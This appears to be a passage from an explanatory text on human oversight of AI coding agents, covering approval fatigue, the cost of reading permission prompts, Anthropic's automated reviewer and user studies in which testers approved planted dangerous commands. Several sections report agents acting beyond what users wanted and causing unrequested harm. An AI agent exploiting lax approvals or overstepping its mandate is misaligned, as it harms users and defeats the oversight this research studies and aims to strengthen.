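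Accepting a request and accepting a bargaining offer require different values of w, the weight a person gives to the partner's gain. Accepting a request that loses the principal 3 points and gains the agent 4 has a value of −3 + 4w, so the principal accepts when w is above 3/4. Accepting $2 out of $10 has a value of 2 + 8w, so the responder accepts even if w is zero and refuses only if w is below −1/4.

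A higher w makes people more willing to accept in both games. Caring more about a human partner's gains can therefore explain the interruption game but not the refusals in the ultimatum game, where people must have been willing to give up money to reduce the other person's gain. Inequity aversion implies this negative weight on the gains of someone who is ahead. For an offer of $2, the limit of α = 1/3 is equivalent to w = −1/4.

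But inequity aversion alone cannot explain why people in the interruption game more readily helped a partner they believed was a person. Their earnings depended on the joint score, so accepting a request did not put the partner ahead at their expense. The explanation would also require people to value helping a person more than helping a machine.

Students in Osaka showed some evidence of both tendencies. They offered an average of 41.7 points to other students but only 38.2 to the AI, even though they accepted unfair offers from both about equally often. They may have been more generous towards people, or more afraid that a person would refuse. The fall in refusals when another student stood to lose money also fits, because refusing then meant hurting a person who had not made the offer.

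But Kamar and colleagues' explanation of the partner effect, that it occurs when the value of a request is unclear, does not carry over to bargaining. The value of a $2 offer is clear, yet people accepted it much less often from a supposed person than from a computer. Clear payoffs may remove a preference for helping people but not a wish to punish them.

The two experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and sums of money, so the effect of refusing is only one of several possible explanations. A variant called the *impunity game* could test it. In this game, a responder who refuses gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps their own share, so refusing does not punish the proposer. Some people refuse unfair offers even then, perhaps to protect their self-respect. Experimenters could present the same offers as coming from a person or a computer. If people accept fewer human offers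 because they want to take the proposer's money away, they should accept human and computer offers equally often in this game.

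## Permission prompts from coding agents

A coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that writes software, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Before some actions, such as running a command that deletes a folder, it pauses and displays a permission prompt showing what it is about to do. The developer can approve immediately, read further before deciding, or refuse. Most of these actions are routine, but a bad one can destroy data or expose a password. The developer may need time to work out what a request is worth, whereas the responder in an ultimatum game can see the value of an offer at once.

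### When a prompt is worth reading

A developer who refused everything would get no use out of the agent, so the practical choice is between approving unread and reading first. Let q be the chance that the action is harmful, d the chance that a reader notices the harm, L the loss if the action goes ahead, and r the cost of reading. Reading is worthwhile when

qdL > r.

Suppose reading a prompt takes 20 seconds, a harmful action would destroy 10 hours of work (36,000 seconds), and a developer who reads the prompts notices 80% of harmful actions. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, reading saves an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × 36,000 = 28.8 seconds, more than the 20 it takes. If only one in 2,000 is harmful, reading saves 14.4 seconds, so the developer does better on average to approve without reading. The break-even rate is one harmful action in 1,440.

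Skimming can be worthwhile when full reading is not. If one action in 2,000 is harmful, a two-second glance that catches 20% of harmful actions saves 3.6 seconds on average. The example counts only the developer's time, but L has to include other people's losses too, such as those of customers whose data a command leaks.

Deleting a database risks more than listing the files in a folder, so a sensible developer reads some kinds of permission request and approves others without reading them. If the prompts were identical, reading a random share of them would be a mistake, like probability matching with alarms.

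One check can also cover many actions. Ten actions that are each harmful one time in 2,000 are not worth checking for 20 seconds each, but a 60-second check of all ten before they run would save 144 seconds on average if the user noticed harm as well as in separate checks. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models a related problem, which is when an agent should stop during a long task and ask the user to confirm its work. The model weighs the time spent on checks against the time lost when an early mistake forces the user to redo later steps. In a test with 48 people, checks at the points calculated by the model cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end.

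### Approval rates in everyday use

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of its permission prompts in early 2026. It also says that constant clicking leads to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In March, Anthropic introduced an automated reviewer that could take over most of these decisions (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the approval rate at 97%.

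The refusal rate therefore fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have grown less careful, the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions, or the mix of users may have changed. Neither post describes the period or the users behind its figure, so the drop is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

A high approval rate doesn't show that people approve too much. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a developer who stopped every harmful action and approved all the others would approve 99.9% of them. At a 97% approval rate, users refuse 30 actions in 1,000, so at that rate of harm, nearly all the actions they refuse must be unwanted or misunderstood rather than harmful.

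The overall approval rate also barely changes with how carefully people read. One developer might catch 80% of harmful actions and another 14%, while both treat harmless actions the same way. Over 1,000 prompts that include one harmful action, the first would refuse on average only 0.66 more actions than the second. Their approval rates would differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, although the second would let through more than four times as many harmful actions.

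To support its account of habitual clicking, Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they are evidently willing to push back. But the contrast with single-command prompts fits approval fatigue and sensible allocation of attention equally well. Under the baseline, users would also reject plans more often, because a plan covers many actions and a reader is much more likely to find a misunderstanding in it than a danger in a single command.

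According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. A developer who does this approves future actions without reading them, including kinds that would have been worth reading. This may still be reasonable for someone working on a disposable copy of a project, where L is small.

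Between May and June 2026, Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions by having a model grade those that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. These are not rates for ordinary sessions. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A gap could also arise if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode than in the other.

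### The study with 1,053 testers

Field data cannot show how many harmful actions people miss, because nobody has a full list of those actions. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment, for which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers to take part in what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the experiment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

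Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic compared the answers with what its automated reviewer did when it judged the same commands:

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
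|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated reviewer stopped 89%. (Anthropic published the totals and the two cells where the answers differed. The other two cells follow by subtraction.)

Adding the testers' refusals to those of the software reviewer would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused 15% of the commands the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands the reviewer missed were apparently harder for people to catch as well, so a person who approves as quickly as these testers did would be a poor backup.

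The 13.6% depends on both whether people read the prompt and whether they recognised the danger. If people who read the prompt notice the danger 80% of the time, then about 17% of the testers read it. If all the testers read it, most either missed the danger or didn't mind it. Reading times would have helped to distinguish these cases, but Anthropic's post doesn't give them.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Either approval fatigue or learning could explain this decline. Every harmless prompt is some evidence that harm is rare, and the rarer harm is, the less a tester gains by reading the prompts. The adaptive robot in the Frozen Lake game used a simple formula to update its estimate of compliance. By the same formula, a tester who starts with no idea of the rate of harm and then sees n harmless prompts expects the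 next one to be harmful with probability 1/(n + 2). After 50 prompts that is still about 2%, far above the example's threshold of one in 1,440, and it would fall below the threshold only after 1,439 harmless prompts in a row. But developers bring experience from earlier sessions and may begin with a much lower estimate.

The late group may also have differed from the early one, because only people who had long sessions or clicked quickly could reach 50 prompts. Anthropic does not report how the experimenters chose when to show the dangerous prompt or how many testers were in each group.

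### What the testers had to lose

The loss L in the baseline was close to zero for the testers themselves, because the files were not theirs and no one had told them that careless approvals would matter. If they cared only about finishing the session, approving without reading was the better choice no matter how often the actions were harmful. They might have read more on their own projects. But people who know they are being evaluated often take extra care, so the study could also make developers look more attentive than they are. Repeating the study with a bonus that testers lose if they approve a harmful action would show how much their lack of a stake mattered.

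Anthropic, which sells the product that did better, designed the comparison and published the results in a company post without the list of commands or the individual answers. The test commands may have resembled the ones its reviewer was built to block. Anthropic also did not report how often either side refused harmless commands, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

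Anthropic had tested for such false alarms separately. It reports in its engineering post on the reviewer that an earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use. That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic acknowledges in the same post that the reviewer is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

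Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI tools, agrees that constant requests for approval do not lead to safe behaviour, but he points out that the reviewer would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim about how well the reviewer resists hostile instructions hidden in web pages and files.

The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to be due to chance, and closing it would take much more care. The study is good evidence that people with nothing at stake overlook dangerous commands among routine ones, but much weaker evidence of how often developers do so when their own work is at risk.

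### Experiments by other researchers

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who do not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had given it and seven went beyond those tasks. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of those that went beyond the tasks.

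These participants clearly distinguished between the two kinds of action, and their approval of unnecessary actions depended on what was at stake. They approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight 88% of the time, but a public post saying the user was travelling only 21% of the time. Approving an unnecessary action can be reasonable, since many travellers would be glad of the call. The experiment did not assign values to the actions, so the 40% is not an error rate.

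People approved many unnecessary actions even when they got fewer prompts, which should have reduced approval fatigue. A second group of 44 saw only ten prompts, because a model had already approved eight of the necessary actions. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds in the first group, but still approved 46% of the unnecessary actions. A third group of 35 could set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved two thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about.

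The third group stopped only 40% of all unnecessary actions, compared with 60% in the first group. Part of the difference may come from recruitment, because Yan assigned the later participants only to the third group. People who have written their own rules may also feel they have already dealt with the risk. The results don't support the idea that fewer prompts alone make people more careful. However, participants saw at most 18 prompts in about eleven minutes, so few can have been very tired of them.

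What a prompt displays matters too. In Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 unpaid volunteers judged 12 requests each from an agent working with email, documents and purchases. Half of the requests broke restrictions that the user had set. The researchers gave each group of 20 a different kind of prompt:

| What the prompt displayed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
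|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The short description often left out information people needed. In terms of the baseline, d was low, and reading the prompt more carefully would not have raised it much. The last version's advantage over the plain log is uncertain, because a difference that size could easily arise by chance in groups this small.

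These figures give a rough estimate of the threshold based on behaviour. With the best prompt, people took 17 seconds longer than with the short description, and refused an extra 31% of harmful requests and an extra 6% of harmless ones. If a harmful request would destroy 10 hours of work, the best prompt saves more time than it takes when more than about one request in 660 is harmful. If each extra refusal of a harmless request wastes a minute, the threshold rises to about one in 540.

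The real threshold is probably higher still. On average, half of the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, so they had good reason to examine each one. When harm is rare, people are likely to look less closely and catch less of it. Even with the short description, the volunteers stopped 45% of harmful requests, about three times the share that Anthropic's testers stopped, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to attribute the gap to rarity alone.

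### Trust, habit or haste

People may approve prompts without reading them out of trust in the agent, habit or haste. Surveys of developers show signs of all three. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about prompts. Nearly half (48%) said they read prompts carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

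Much of what these practitioners described follows the baseline. About three quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, where L is large. Nearly two thirds did the same for unexpected requests, where q may be high. Most were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, where mistakes do less damage.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, fits the baseline less well. In the survey, 64% said they often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was sensibly lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet and outside services, at 36%. But developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm if it failed reported approving without close review more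 often than others for six of the seven kinds. Under the baseline, they should review more closely because they have more to lose, unless other safeguards protect them.

Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions this way, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were only slightly less likely than others to often approve some kind of action without close review (61% compared with 67%, a difference that could be due to chance). Some of them may expect to catch mistakes in the finished code, but a deleted database or a leaked password may not show up there.

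All these answers are self-reports, and people are not always good judges of their own attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the automatic checks did not reveal the fault, participants missed it in 43 of 71 tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

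Dissanayake and colleagues also found weak evidence that people's care fades quickly after a visible failure. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came straight after such a failure, but only one of 11 when a faultless task came in between. Someone who keeps a running estimate of the agent's reliability should not change it that much after a single success. The samples are small, and the experiment involved finished code rather than permission to act.

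Trust, habit and haste need different remedies, and an experiment could tell them apart. If people trust the agent too much, telling them how often its requests are harmful should make them read more. If they are in a hurry, giving them more time or paying them to catch errors should help. If they know the rate and have enough time but still click through, that would suggest habit. None of the experiments described here varied the rate of harmful requests or what participants stood to lose by approving one.

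### Reading what an automated reviewer has checked

According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions of Claude Code enable an automated reviewer by default for every type of customer. The reviewer blocks actions it classifies as risky, and the agent then tries another approach or prompts the user.

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful and that the reviewer blocks 89% of harmful actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. About one in 9,000 of the actions it lets through is then harmful, though this is only a rough estimate because the blocking rates come from separate tests. With a possible loss of 10 hours, as in the earlier example, reading one of these actions would save 3.2 seconds on average, less than the 20 seconds it takes. If the possible loss is 1,000 hours, reading saves 320 seconds on average and is worthwhile again. Anthropic still advises people to review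 high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

By contrast, nearly one in five blocked actions is harmful. If the agent asks for permission to take a blocked action, reading the request saves well over an hour on average. A developer who has learned to approve nearly everything would have to treat this prompt quite differently from the old ones, even if it looks much the same.
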